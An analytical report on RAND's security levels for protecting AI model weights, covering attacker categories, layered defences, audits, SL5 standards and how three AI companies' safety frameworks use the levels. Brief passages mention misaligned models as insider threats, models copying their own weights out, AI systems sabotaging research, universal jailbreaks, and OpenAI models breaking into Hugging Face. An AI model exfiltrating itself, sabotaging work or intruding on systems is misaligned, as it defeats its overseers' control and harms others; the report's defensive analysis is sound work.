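NIST SP 800-171 sets security requirements for contractors that keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own systems. CMMC is the Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors, and its Level 3, still unfinished when RAND published, deals with skilled and persistent attackers. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, and High is its strictest baseline. Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information is intelligence material that requires both a Top Secret clearance and permission for the particular compartment.

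At SL3 and SL4, RAND borrows measures from these standards but does not require certification. A developer can follow the SL4 list without obtaining FedRAMP certification, for example. The references make the levels easier for officials to judge. Someone who has worked with defence contractors will have a fair idea of how strict SL3 is, even if they have never seen a neural network. However, the standards do not address the particular difficulty of protecting weights, which is that many people and programs have to use a file that almost nobody should be able to copy.

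SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. At SL1, the security team may be a single person. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

SL3 changes how the company's own researchers work. They can no longer read the weights directly or make their own copies. RAND offers three ways to let them carry on with their research:

- They use a small set of functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns only the model's answer.
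- They run any code they like in a secure environment that lets very little data out.
- They work freely with the weights in a room with no outside connections, where guards or other checks stop them from carrying storage devices in or out.

RAND notes that many existing ways of working, such as using popular software to find errors in models or study how they work inside, fit none of the three because they give full access to the weights. RAND would also limit access to the isolated room to 50 people and let no more than 20 make copies of the weights.

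RAND suggests that the secure environment's total yearly output might be less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests that each approved researcher might receive 1 gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. Fifty accounts could then take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of the model, so the two suggestions are inconsistent.

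Limits per person work well against a lone insider, but only a limit on the total works against someone who has taken over the whole team's accounts. A thief who rounds each weight from 16 bits to 4 needs to copy only 250 gigabytes. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a month per person, one dishonest researcher would need almost 21 years to copy that much, while an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months.

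SL4 sets a total data limit on every connection and enforces it in hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry much data. RAND suggests a limit of 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At roughly four characters to a token, one protected installation could send all its users combined only about 400 tokens a second. A company with millions of customers would need many installations or a looser limit. RAND allows for several installations and says the right figure needs more research.

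A company could buy most of what SL2 requires, but the higher levels also require changes to its staffing and decision-making. At SL3 the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and one of them should have direct experience with attackers as capable as states. At SL4 the team should have about 100 people, at least ten of them with such experience. It should also be able to veto decisions about products and working practices that might weaken security, even commercially important ones.

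### Many attempts

A defence that stops nearly every attack can still fail if there are enough attacks. Suppose that 100 independent operations target a company, each with a 2 per cent chance of stealing its weights. The chance that all of them fail is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 per cent.

With ten operations, the chance of a theft would be about 18 per cent. To keep that chance to 10 per cent over 100 operations, the company would have to cut the chance of theft in each operation from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

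Real operations are not fully independent. If all 100 rely on the same trick and the company has blocked it, the later attempts add almost nothing to the chance of success. A failed attempt may also alert the company. But an attacker can learn from failure, and a state that badly wants the weights can try a different route each time.

The definition of SL4 does not specify a number of attempts or a period of time. A system that stops 98 of 100 operations has thwarted most of them, but a single successful theft is enough to leak the weights permanently. Anyone who relies on SL4 therefore also needs to estimate how many operations the company will face. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success but does not account for this in the scores.

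A low score can mislead for the same reason. An attack at the top of the band for a score of 1 succeeds one time in five. Ten independent attempts would give the attackers an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, even though the attack counts as infeasible for them under the assignment rule.

### Several layers

The main protection against attackers with unknown tools is to have more than one barrier. The typical unknown tool is a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. A criminal group might have a few zero-days and a leading state might have dozens, so defences that could stop the group may fail against the state.

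RAND therefore asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each layer and must get through all of them. The chance of success is 9 per cent with two layers (0.3 × 0.3), 0.8 per cent with four and about 0.007 per cent with eight. If 100 independent operations each faced these odds, doubling the layers from four to eight would cut the chance that at least one succeeds from about 56 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

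The calculation fails if the layers share a component. Eight layers may all run on the same operating system or rely on the same login service. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker knows a flaw that opens every layer at once, and that the odds are as before if the attacker doesn't know one.

| Level | Layers | Chance of a breach if the layers are independent | Chance of a breach with a 5 per cent risk of a shared flaw |
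|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 9% | About 14% |
| SL4 | 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| SL5 | 8 | 0.007% | 5.0% |

Going from four layers to eight now barely reduces the risk, because nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. The company would do better to find the shared component and replace it in some of the layers.

An insider can have the same effect without any flaw in the software. If an engineer's job gives her legitimate access through six of the eight layers, she has only two left to defeat, and the chance goes back up to 9 per cent. Experts told RAND that even well-protected systems may have "break glass" access for emergencies or legal requests, which can give one person all the relevant encryption keys. The eight layers may not stop such a person at all. SL5 includes a ban on alternative ways to recover keys, but this means the company cannot recover a key it loses.

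It is hard to know in advance whether layers are independent. RAND wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security. This is sensible because a layer that fails in a test may share its weakness with layers the testers have not examined.

### One scale for very different attackers

OC3 includes both a gang of ten professional hackers and a single disgruntled employee. The gang has money and skill but starts outside the company, while the employee may know little about hacking but already has access. Nevo and colleagues grouped them together because a solid defence against either costs about the same.

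Some defences also work against both outside hackers and insiders. A hacker who steals an employee's password gets that employee's access, so reducing the number of people with access helps against both groups. Other measures work mainly against one group. Background checks do little against a foreign gang, and faster patching does little against a researcher who already has permission to use the weights. The SL3 list combines the measures needed against every kind of attacker in the category.

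This makes the list safe but hides differences between companies. One company might have excellent defences against outside hackers and almost none against its own staff, while another might have the opposite. Neither reaches SL3, and a report that gave only their levels would make them look alike, although they need to fix different things.

The scores for OC3 have a similar problem, because each one reflects whichever attacker in the category is best at that attack. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, but a reader cannot tell whether the 4 applies to a crime syndicate, a terrorist organisation or a firm engaged in industrial espionage.

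Attackers differ in funding, skill, staff, existing access and infrastructure, but RAND ranks them on a single scale, where each category has all the capabilities of the categories below it. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification and advises companies to choose the category that fits best and then adjust. For example, a small group might know more about AI chips than most intelligence services do but have no money and no spies, so no single category would describe it well.

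The scale also leaves out a company's relationship with its own government. RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign country trying to steal the weights in secret. It warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights if their own country's intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations at home. Such a service might send police to the data centre and would have much less reason to fear retaliation.

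The scores record what the experts thought feasible in 2024, and AI may change them. RAND expected deceptive messages tailored to individual employees to be among the first attacks that AI would improve, since language models were already automating them. The categories can accommodate such changes because they compare an operation's capability with that of a given number of people, whether or not the attacker employs that many. A lone hacker whose AI tools did the work of ten experienced professionals, and who had the infrastructure to match, would belong in OC3.

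## What it takes to show that a level has been met

A developer that says it is "at SL3" could mean that a criminal gang or a dishonest employee who tried to steal the weights would probably fail, which is the aim in RAND's definition. It could mean that it has put every measure on RAND's SL3 list in place, which is the benchmark. Or it could mean that an assessor has checked its systems against a written set of controls, as an audited standard requires.

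| What "SL3" refers to | What has to be true | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | Gangs and insiders would probably fail | Realistic attacks that failed, judged by people who know such attackers |
| The benchmark | RAND's measures are in place | An inventory of the company's defences, compared with the list |
| An audited standard | An assessor finds the required controls present and working | A report that names the system, the controls and the date |

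### How the three can come apart

Suppose a developer has 60 employees and keeps its only copy of the weights in a locked room with no outside connection. Four people may enter, always in pairs, and guards search them on the way out. A foreign gang or any one of the four would find the weights very hard to steal. The developer probably meets the aim of SL3, but it fails the benchmark if it lacks other measures RAND wants at that level, such as security staff with experience of state-backed hackers, decoy systems that lure intruders into revealing themselves, and test attacks by an elite outside team.

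A larger developer might have every measure on the SL3 list and still not achieve the level's aim. For example, it might require a second person to approve sensitive requests, but its engineers are busy and approve one another's requests without reading them. An employee could then get approval to copy the weights and steal them.

An audit might not catch this, because the approval system exists and its logs are complete. An audit also covers only the systems that the company and the assessor agree to examine. If the developer submits the servers that handle customer requests but leaves out a research cluster with another copy of the weights, it can receive an accurate certificate while the weights remain exposed. RAND considered five environments where a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public API, and installation on another organisation's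 machines. Unless a company says which of the five its claim covers, it is hard to tell what reaching a level means.

RAND said its lists should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them, and it did not intend the lists for certification. It later described its levels for algorithmic insights as "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

A company can follow every instruction in a very flexible framework and still be insecure, but a very prescriptive framework may lead staff to work through the list and neglect weaknesses peculiar to their own systems. RAND leaned towards prescription but suggested using its lists as a rough guide. A company that falls short on many items is probably not safe from the attackers in question, but one that differs on a few may have reached the same result another way. According to a footnote quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*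 (2025), Google DeepMind has adopted RAND's goals and principles but not its benchmarks.

Outsiders care most about the aim, but it is the hardest of the three for them to check. They can compare a company's defences with a list, but this is useful only if the list is a good guide to whether attackers would fail.

### How far the experts agreed

The list is a better guide to some levels than to others. RAND reports that its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed over details at SL3. Some wanted the SL3 list slightly stricter, others slightly looser, and some would have added or removed a few measures.

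Experts disagreed about what could work at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, including the most capable states, which would make the extra measures at SL4 and SL5 unnecessary. Others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, in which case even SL5 would not meet its own definition. RAND looked for reasonable compromises between the conflicting advice. A company could therefore complete the SL5 list and a respected expert could still consider its weights unsafe.

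In their estimates of individual attacks, the experts also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about spies, break-ins and tampered supplies. The most likely explanation is that software flaws get published and counted while most state operations stay secret, so people with access to classified information start from different evidence than people without it.

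RAND also found more agreement about which measures belonged on each list than about which ones provided the most protection. If a company has nine measures out of ten, an assessor therefore cannot say how much protection the missing one would have added. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would most harm a company's productivity, collaboration and culture, so they are also the ones a company would most want to skip.

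Almost everyone agreed that a company needs modern, well-run basic infrastructure before anything else will work, and that the most promising next step was confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. In mid-2024, confidential computing was not ready for commercial use at this scale.

This was one reason RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible". The SL5 list includes equipment that did not exist yet, such as a machine-learning counterpart to the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses encryption keys without releasing them. RAND had left out measures that needed novel research, so the obstacles were mainly engineering, time and money. It also thought companies would probably need help from the national security community.

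### Turning measures into controls

An assessor needs more precise instructions than RAND gave in 2024. In NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, each control has a number, a requirement and a discussion of its purpose. The requirement often contains blanks. Control AC-3(2), for instance, requires an organisation to enforce approval by two people for certain actions, and the organisation decides which ones. An overlay can fill in such a blank or add guidance on how to fill it.

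RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, adapts 262 controls from the catalogue to the protection of model weights. The controls address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND thinks a company could introduce these controls step by step in six to 12 months. In 2024 RAND counted eight of its 38 attack vectors as out of reach for gangs and insiders, which left 30, so it has probably since added attacks to the list, split some of them, or decided that some are easier than it had thought.

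With 262 controls, a developer and an assessor can discuss specific gaps instead of whether the company is "roughly SL3". But a count of completed controls would be a poor summary, because a company with 250 of the 262 might still lack the one that stops employees from copying the weights.

The only standard for SL5 so far is a partial draft, version 0.1, from March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together AI developers, data-centre companies and security specialists. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thank Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, who had also advised RAND, along with OpenAI's head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months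 of choosing to. It does not expect them to run at SL5 all the time.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore concentrates on things that take years to put in place, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. Its web edition, updated in June, lists 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families. Thiergart and colleagues plan to add most of the controls from existing high-security schemes, including the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which covers cloud systems that hold secret information. A developer that met all 43 controls would not yet have reached SL5.

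Research, training and internal use would all take place on a network with no outside connection. The weights would be kept on that network in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed software could run. Researchers could not write and run code interactively in the enclaves. AI systems could design and run experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined machines with few privileges.

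A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth would hold even if the other defences failed. Data too large to send within the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging the adjustments each calculates. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative workaround in which the sites would train separately and exchange updates once a day by physical delivery.

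The rules for buildings come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US officials handle Sensitive Compartmented Information:

- Windows are prohibited unless a safety code requires them, and then they must stay shut and be shielded.
- Metal shielding keeps radio signals in, and wireless devices are banned.
- Visitors and staff pass through a pair of interlocking doors, so that nobody can follow an authorised person inside.
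- At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else.
- Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked away.

The draft borrows the physical rules of classified work but replaces independent approval with the company's own. Under the government's scheme, officials accredit the room and grant the clearances. In the draft, the company's chief security officer or a site manager accredits the building, and the company's own vetting scheme replaces government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues call this scheme the strongest approximation a private company can feasibly manage, and leave open whether it is enough without government involvement.

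Some controls also leave details to the company. For two-person approval, Thiergart and colleagues emphasize actions that involve the weights or the keys that protect them, and require at least one of the two people to hold the highest clearance. But each company decides which actions need approval, so two companies could both comply even if one required approval for far more actions than the other.

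The draft also defines SL5 more broadly than RAND did, whose level concerns the secrecy of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the secrecy, integrity and availability of the weights, the research behind them, and the data going in and out. They count misaligned models as an insider threat, though the draft has no measures specific to them. Anyone who claims to meet SL5 therefore needs to say which definition they are using.

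### A data centre that only runs the model

Thiergart and colleagues designed their network for a developer whose models have begun to do most of its research, making internal use of a model worth more than selling access to it. They did not design it to serve customers. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart had said it was an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users at all under SL5.

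RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, also from August 2026, gives a partial answer. It describes a building for inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. RAND designed it as an SL5 facility and says developers could build it today with proven technologies.

The design divides the computer system into strictly separated parts. Some are joined by data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction, so a hacker who breaks into the receiving machine cannot use the link to send anything back. For the most important components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that a circuit or protocol does what its specification says. Such proofs are practical only for simple systems, so the design omits every feature that the building does not need.

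Strict separation makes everyday use harder because, as RAND notes, it limits connectivity, fixes the software and restricts physical access. An ordinary AI service gets frequent software updates and lets its models search the web or use customers' applications, which would be hard to do under all three limits. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it does not suit general use.

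This is consistent with RAND's 2024 report, which dealt with whole companies that train, study and sell models. The new design covers one activity in one building. RAND advises beginning detailed engineering and prototypes, but nobody has built the building yet, so testers cannot attack it. Even with an SL5 building, if a developer first trains a model on an SL3 network, a state can steal it before the developer moves it.

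Training hardware also remains a problem. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a secure area in the host computer's processor, and makers of such chips do not claim that the chips withstand physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because adding such protection takes years.

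### Who could check

The company's own security staff are the cheapest assessors and know its systems best, but they have an interest in the result, since a higher level may let the company release a model sooner. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", because self-assessment has a poor record in other industries. Publishing a full account of the defences would not solve this, since it would be useful to a thief. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors see the confidential details and publish only their conclusions.

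Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and a view of the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

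An assurance level measures how good the evidence is for a company's security level. A company might have SL4 defences but only an AAL-1 audit to show for them, so an outsider would have to take much of the claim on trust. Another might have an AAL-2 audit which shows convincingly that it is only at SL2. A government deciding whether to rely on a company needs to know both levels.

Brundage and colleagues also point out that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so they want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when those no longer hold. They would combine periodic deep reviews with automatic monitoring, and look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they judge. An auditor who knew the defences of several developers would be an attractive target for spies, so they suggest showing the most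 sensitive details only on the company's premises, to part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Government intelligence agencies know how states break into systems because they do it themselves, and private auditors mostly lack this knowledge. But some companies may also want to guard against their own government, so they would be reluctant to show it every weakness. Thiergart (2025) raised another difficulty in the talk *Security*, saying that US clearance procedures were too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens.

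RAND has studied how nuclear, chemical and health care regulators get companies to adopt security standards, to draw lessons for AI. Security standards for AI data centres are still at an early stage of development. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank study of gaps in existing rules, treats these buildings as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, analyses threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations, but an inspector would need much more detail to certify a building.

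Some of the checking could be automatic. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk by Aarne, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, proposes that chips produce attestations, which are statements of what the chip is and what software it is running, signed with a key locked inside the chip. A data centre would combine these with records from tamper-evident cameras and door locks, and show them to outsiders. An auditor could then confirm the state of the machines without relying on the company's word. But attestations cover only the machines that produce them, so they cannot reveal a second copy of the weights on a server the auditor doesn't know about.

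### Enforcing a policy or stopping a thief

People who have worked under formal security rules sometimes object to documents with numbered levels because they tend to treat security as the enforcement of a policy, when the policy itself may be wrong. Suppose a company allows only 20 people to copy the weights and enforces this perfectly, but nobody remembers that the backup system copies every disk to another site each night. The company would be complying with its policy even though copies of the weights were leaving the building.

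One reply is to define success by the probability that a theft fails. A model would count as secure against states if even one of the most capable states, having made the model one of its top few cyber targets, had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights over two years. This is close to RAND's definition of SL5, though RAND gives neither a percentage nor a period. Some critics answer that no company could reach 80 per cent against such an attacker while the weights are in use. They also expect companies to refuse the hardest measures, such as complete isolation, and instead adopt weaker ones and call them equivalent.

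One advantage of defining success by odds is that a forgotten backup counts as a failure regardless of the developer's policy. Another is that it shows how much risk remains. A 10 to 20 per cent chance of theft every two years compounds to between 27 and 49 per cent over six years.

The trouble is measuring the odds. If each attack on a system had a 10 per cent chance of success, 29 independent attacks would all fail only about one time in 20 (0.9^29 is about 0.047). So if a company wanted to show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that an attack has less than a 10 per cent chance, it would need at least 29 realistic attacks, all of them failures. The maximum budgets in RAND's attacker categories give an idea of the cost:

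| Attacker simulated | Budget for one operation | Budget for 29 |
|---|---|---|
| OC3, such as a criminal gang | $1 million | $29 million |
| OC4, a state's standard operation | $10 million | $290 million |
| OC5, a state's top-priority operation | $1 billion | $29 billion |

A large developer could afford the tests for OC3. The tests for OC5 would be prohibitively expensive, and each attempt would take so many years that the developer would have replaced the model before it ended. Real testers would save time and money by examining the design and attacking one layer at a time, but they would then be relying on judgement about how the layers work together.

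The objection is therefore strongest at the top levels, where complying with a list is weak evidence because nobody can observe the odds and experts disagree about which measures matter. At SL3, the experts mostly agreed on the list, and a company can afford realistic test attacks, which an assessor can use to find what the list missed.

### Where companies stand

Public estimates of developers' current levels are informal. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated the levels publicly. Her guess is better informed than most because she works closely with security staff at these companies, but she did not name companies or say whether she was judging them by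 RAND's aims or by its lists.

Thiergart also said in the same talk that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops. RAND's SL2 list allows weights only on servers, so any developer where this happened had not completed SL2, however good its other defences were.

Her estimate is more than a year old, and a developer that began serious work on SL3 when she made it could have finished by mid-2026 if RAND's figure of six to 12 months is right. RAND published a detailed SL3 plan in August 2026, which suggests that it thought some developers still needed one, but this is indirect evidence and we can't infer anything about a particular company from it.

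There is less doubt about SL5. The SL5 Task Force's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5, and that on the default path developers will probably not reach it before AI systems can automate AI research. The task force exists to speed up this work, so it has an interest in giving that warning, but its timetable is consistent with it. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 available in 2028 or 2029 and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Even if both dates hold, OpenAI could have such systems a year before it can protect them at SL5.

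## How AI companies wrote the levels into their safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise in their safety frameworks to protect the weights of dangerous models, but they describe that protection in different ways. Google DeepMind attaches a RAND level to each of its main capability thresholds. Anthropic uses its own scale and refers to RAND only for two of its most serious thresholds. OpenAI's public account of its security lists measures and outside audits but does not name a class of attacker they should stop.

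### Google DeepMind attaches a level to each threshold

Google DeepMind released its first safety framework on 17 May 2024, about two weeks before RAND announced its final report. Since version 2.0, in February 2025, the framework has matched capability thresholds with RAND's levels. Google DeepMind lists four versions, and the latest, 3.1, dates from April 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains five main thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. Each one marks the abilities at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and each has a recommended security level.

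| What the model can do | Recommended level | Why Google DeepMind does not ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | These attackers are unlikely to be able to steal weights as an OC3 group could |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm | SL2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, and more security would slow innovation |
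| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates | SL3 | The speed-up would come from models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone matter less |
| Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | SL4 | It accepts that this level may be very costly to innovation |

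The argument about cyberattacks is the least convincing of these. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but expects defenders to adapt after a theft. But a thief could use the model immediately, while defenders would still have to find and fix the flaws it exploits. Many organisations take weeks to install a fix, and RAND's SL1 list allows two weeks.

Google DeepMind has adopted RAND's aims but not its lists of measures, so the level numbers do not mean quite what they mean in RAND's report. Google publishes only a short description of SL3, which "may include" measures that stop one person acting alone, harden the infrastructure and prevent exfiltration. SL4 may add isolation of the weights, better data-centre security and fewer points that an attacker could reach.

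Version 3.1 introduced "Security Level 2+" (SL2+) and raised the recommendation for the three misuse thresholds to that level. SL2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, reviews of training data for tampering, test attacks that imitate skilled and persistent hackers, and round-the-clock incident response.

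SL2+ is therefore meant to defend against the same attackers as RAND's SL3, yet Google DeepMind ranks it lower. An outsider can tell that it lies between SL2 and SL3 but not how close it is to either. Some of the additions are smaller than they look, because RAND's SL2 list already includes 24-hour on-call security staff and tests by outside hackers.

Google DeepMind also allows itself to do less than it recommends. It may continue to develop or deploy a model that has reached a threshold if it decides that its security is adequate for another reason, such as that it matches what others apply to similar models. If two developers followed this rule and each had only SL2 protection for a model that calls for SL3, each could cite the other's security as a reason to continue. Google DeepMind may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

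Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that could automate AI research, but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It believes all its recommended levels would be of limited use to society unless other developers applied them too.

This argument has some merit. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models and a thief has a 10 per cent chance of stealing each one. The chance that at least one model leaks is about 27 per cent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, that chance falls only to about 20 per cent, but if all three do, it falls to 3 per cent. The argument is much weaker for a developer that is well ahead of the others, because nobody can steal an equivalent model elsewhere.

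Google DeepMind also relies on the RAND-based security measures for its two AI research thresholds to help stop a model from copying itself out. In a footnote, the company concedes that RAND did not design the levels specifically for this problem, but calls them "the most useful reference" at present.

### Anthropic's levels have similar names

Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In 2023 an ASL described both a class of models and the protections they needed, but since October 2024 it has described only the protections. ASL numbers do not match RAND's, so a company could meet Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard without reaching RAND's SL3.

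In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once RAND's report was out. RAND published the report in May 2024, but that October Anthropic revised its policy, replacing detailed safeguards with a statement of what they should achieve so that it could adapt them as it learned more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, calls specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Anthropic has at best partly kept its promise, by describing some of its controls elsewhere, such as its limits on outbound bandwidth.

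The October 2024 version also clarified which attackers ASL-3 should stop, and it dropped Anthropic's commitment to protect models at the lower ASL-2 standard against distillation and large-scale attacks. Anthropic reasoned that these models had not reached potentially harmful capabilities, so copying them would do little damage.

Anthropic put ASL-3 into force in May 2025 and narrowed the standard the same month. Under version 2.1 of its policy, from March, the only insiders explicitly outside ASL-3's scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so an employee no longer had to be both to fall outside the standard.

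Anthropic reasoned separately about the two kinds of danger that ASL-3 addresses. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's defences, than through theft, and added that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. For AI research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside, which does not require stealing the weights.

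Even if few employees could steal the weights, the risk of theft may not be small. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. If each of them had a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10 per cent. The true figure might be far lower, and Anthropic may still have defences against people its standard doesn't cover. But SL3 covers insiders, so a company cannot claim SL3 just because it meets ASL-3.

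### Anthropic divides promises from recommendations

In early versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

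Anthropic's reason is similar to Google DeepMind's. If one careful developer pauses to build better protections and the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer also can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic therefore says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not.

RAND's scale appears only among these recommendations. Anthropic asks for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds:

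- **New weapons.** A team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, and develop a new chemical or biological weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more.
- **Automated research.** AI systems could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the automation of AI research had plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

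Anthropic's two plans for itself are less specific and don't include a RAND level. For new weapons, it will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models. For automated research, it will fund "moonshot" projects that look for unusual ways to withstand the world's best-resourced attackers.

SL4 may also be too low for Anthropic's goal at the automated research threshold. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that stealing the weights won't make anyone, even someone backed by a top-tier state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A model that could automate AI research would probably attract top-priority operations by leading states, which SL5 is meant to thwart. But no developer could yet meet a recommendation of SL5.

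The security Anthropic recommends also depends on which attackers are bound by a credible safety regime, because it would be set by the strongest plausible attackers who are not. If a powerful state joined such a regime, developers would no longer need to defend against that state. This follows from grading security by attacker, but a developer would have to be very sure the agreement would hold before relaxing defences that had taken years to build.

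Anthropic addresses insiders again at the automated research threshold, where it recommends controls to prevent even malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to cover both internal tools, which often have fewer restrictions than customer products, and unauthorised changes to the models.

Some firm commitments remain, but they depend on Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that the risk is contained and will delay development if necessary. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their safeguards. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not know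 enough about its competitors to tell whether either condition holds.

### OpenAI relies on its own judgement and on general standards

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, as a beta version in December 2023, five months before RAND's final report. In it, OpenAI promised security "appropriately tailored" to prevent exfiltration of any model whose risk, before safeguards, was "high" or "critical", without defining what would count as appropriate.

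The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability must have sufficient safeguards, including security, before OpenAI deploys it. A model with Critical capability must have them during development too. OpenAI wrote that its approach to Critical models would have to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, and the model itself if it was misaligned. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are enough, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

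The framework also has an appendix on security for High models. Its principles include multi-factor authentication and "least privilege", which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it is hard to evaluate a company's security from principles like these. The principles are sound, but a small company that wants to keep out amateurs could adopt the same ones as a company that expects attacks from a foreign intelligence service.

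In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the document before it had one. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a different model it was preparing to release. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

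OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both events as reasons to strengthen its safeguards throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would rewrite the framework. OpenAI had planned to finish the revision before it had a Critical model, but it may already have had one when the revision began.

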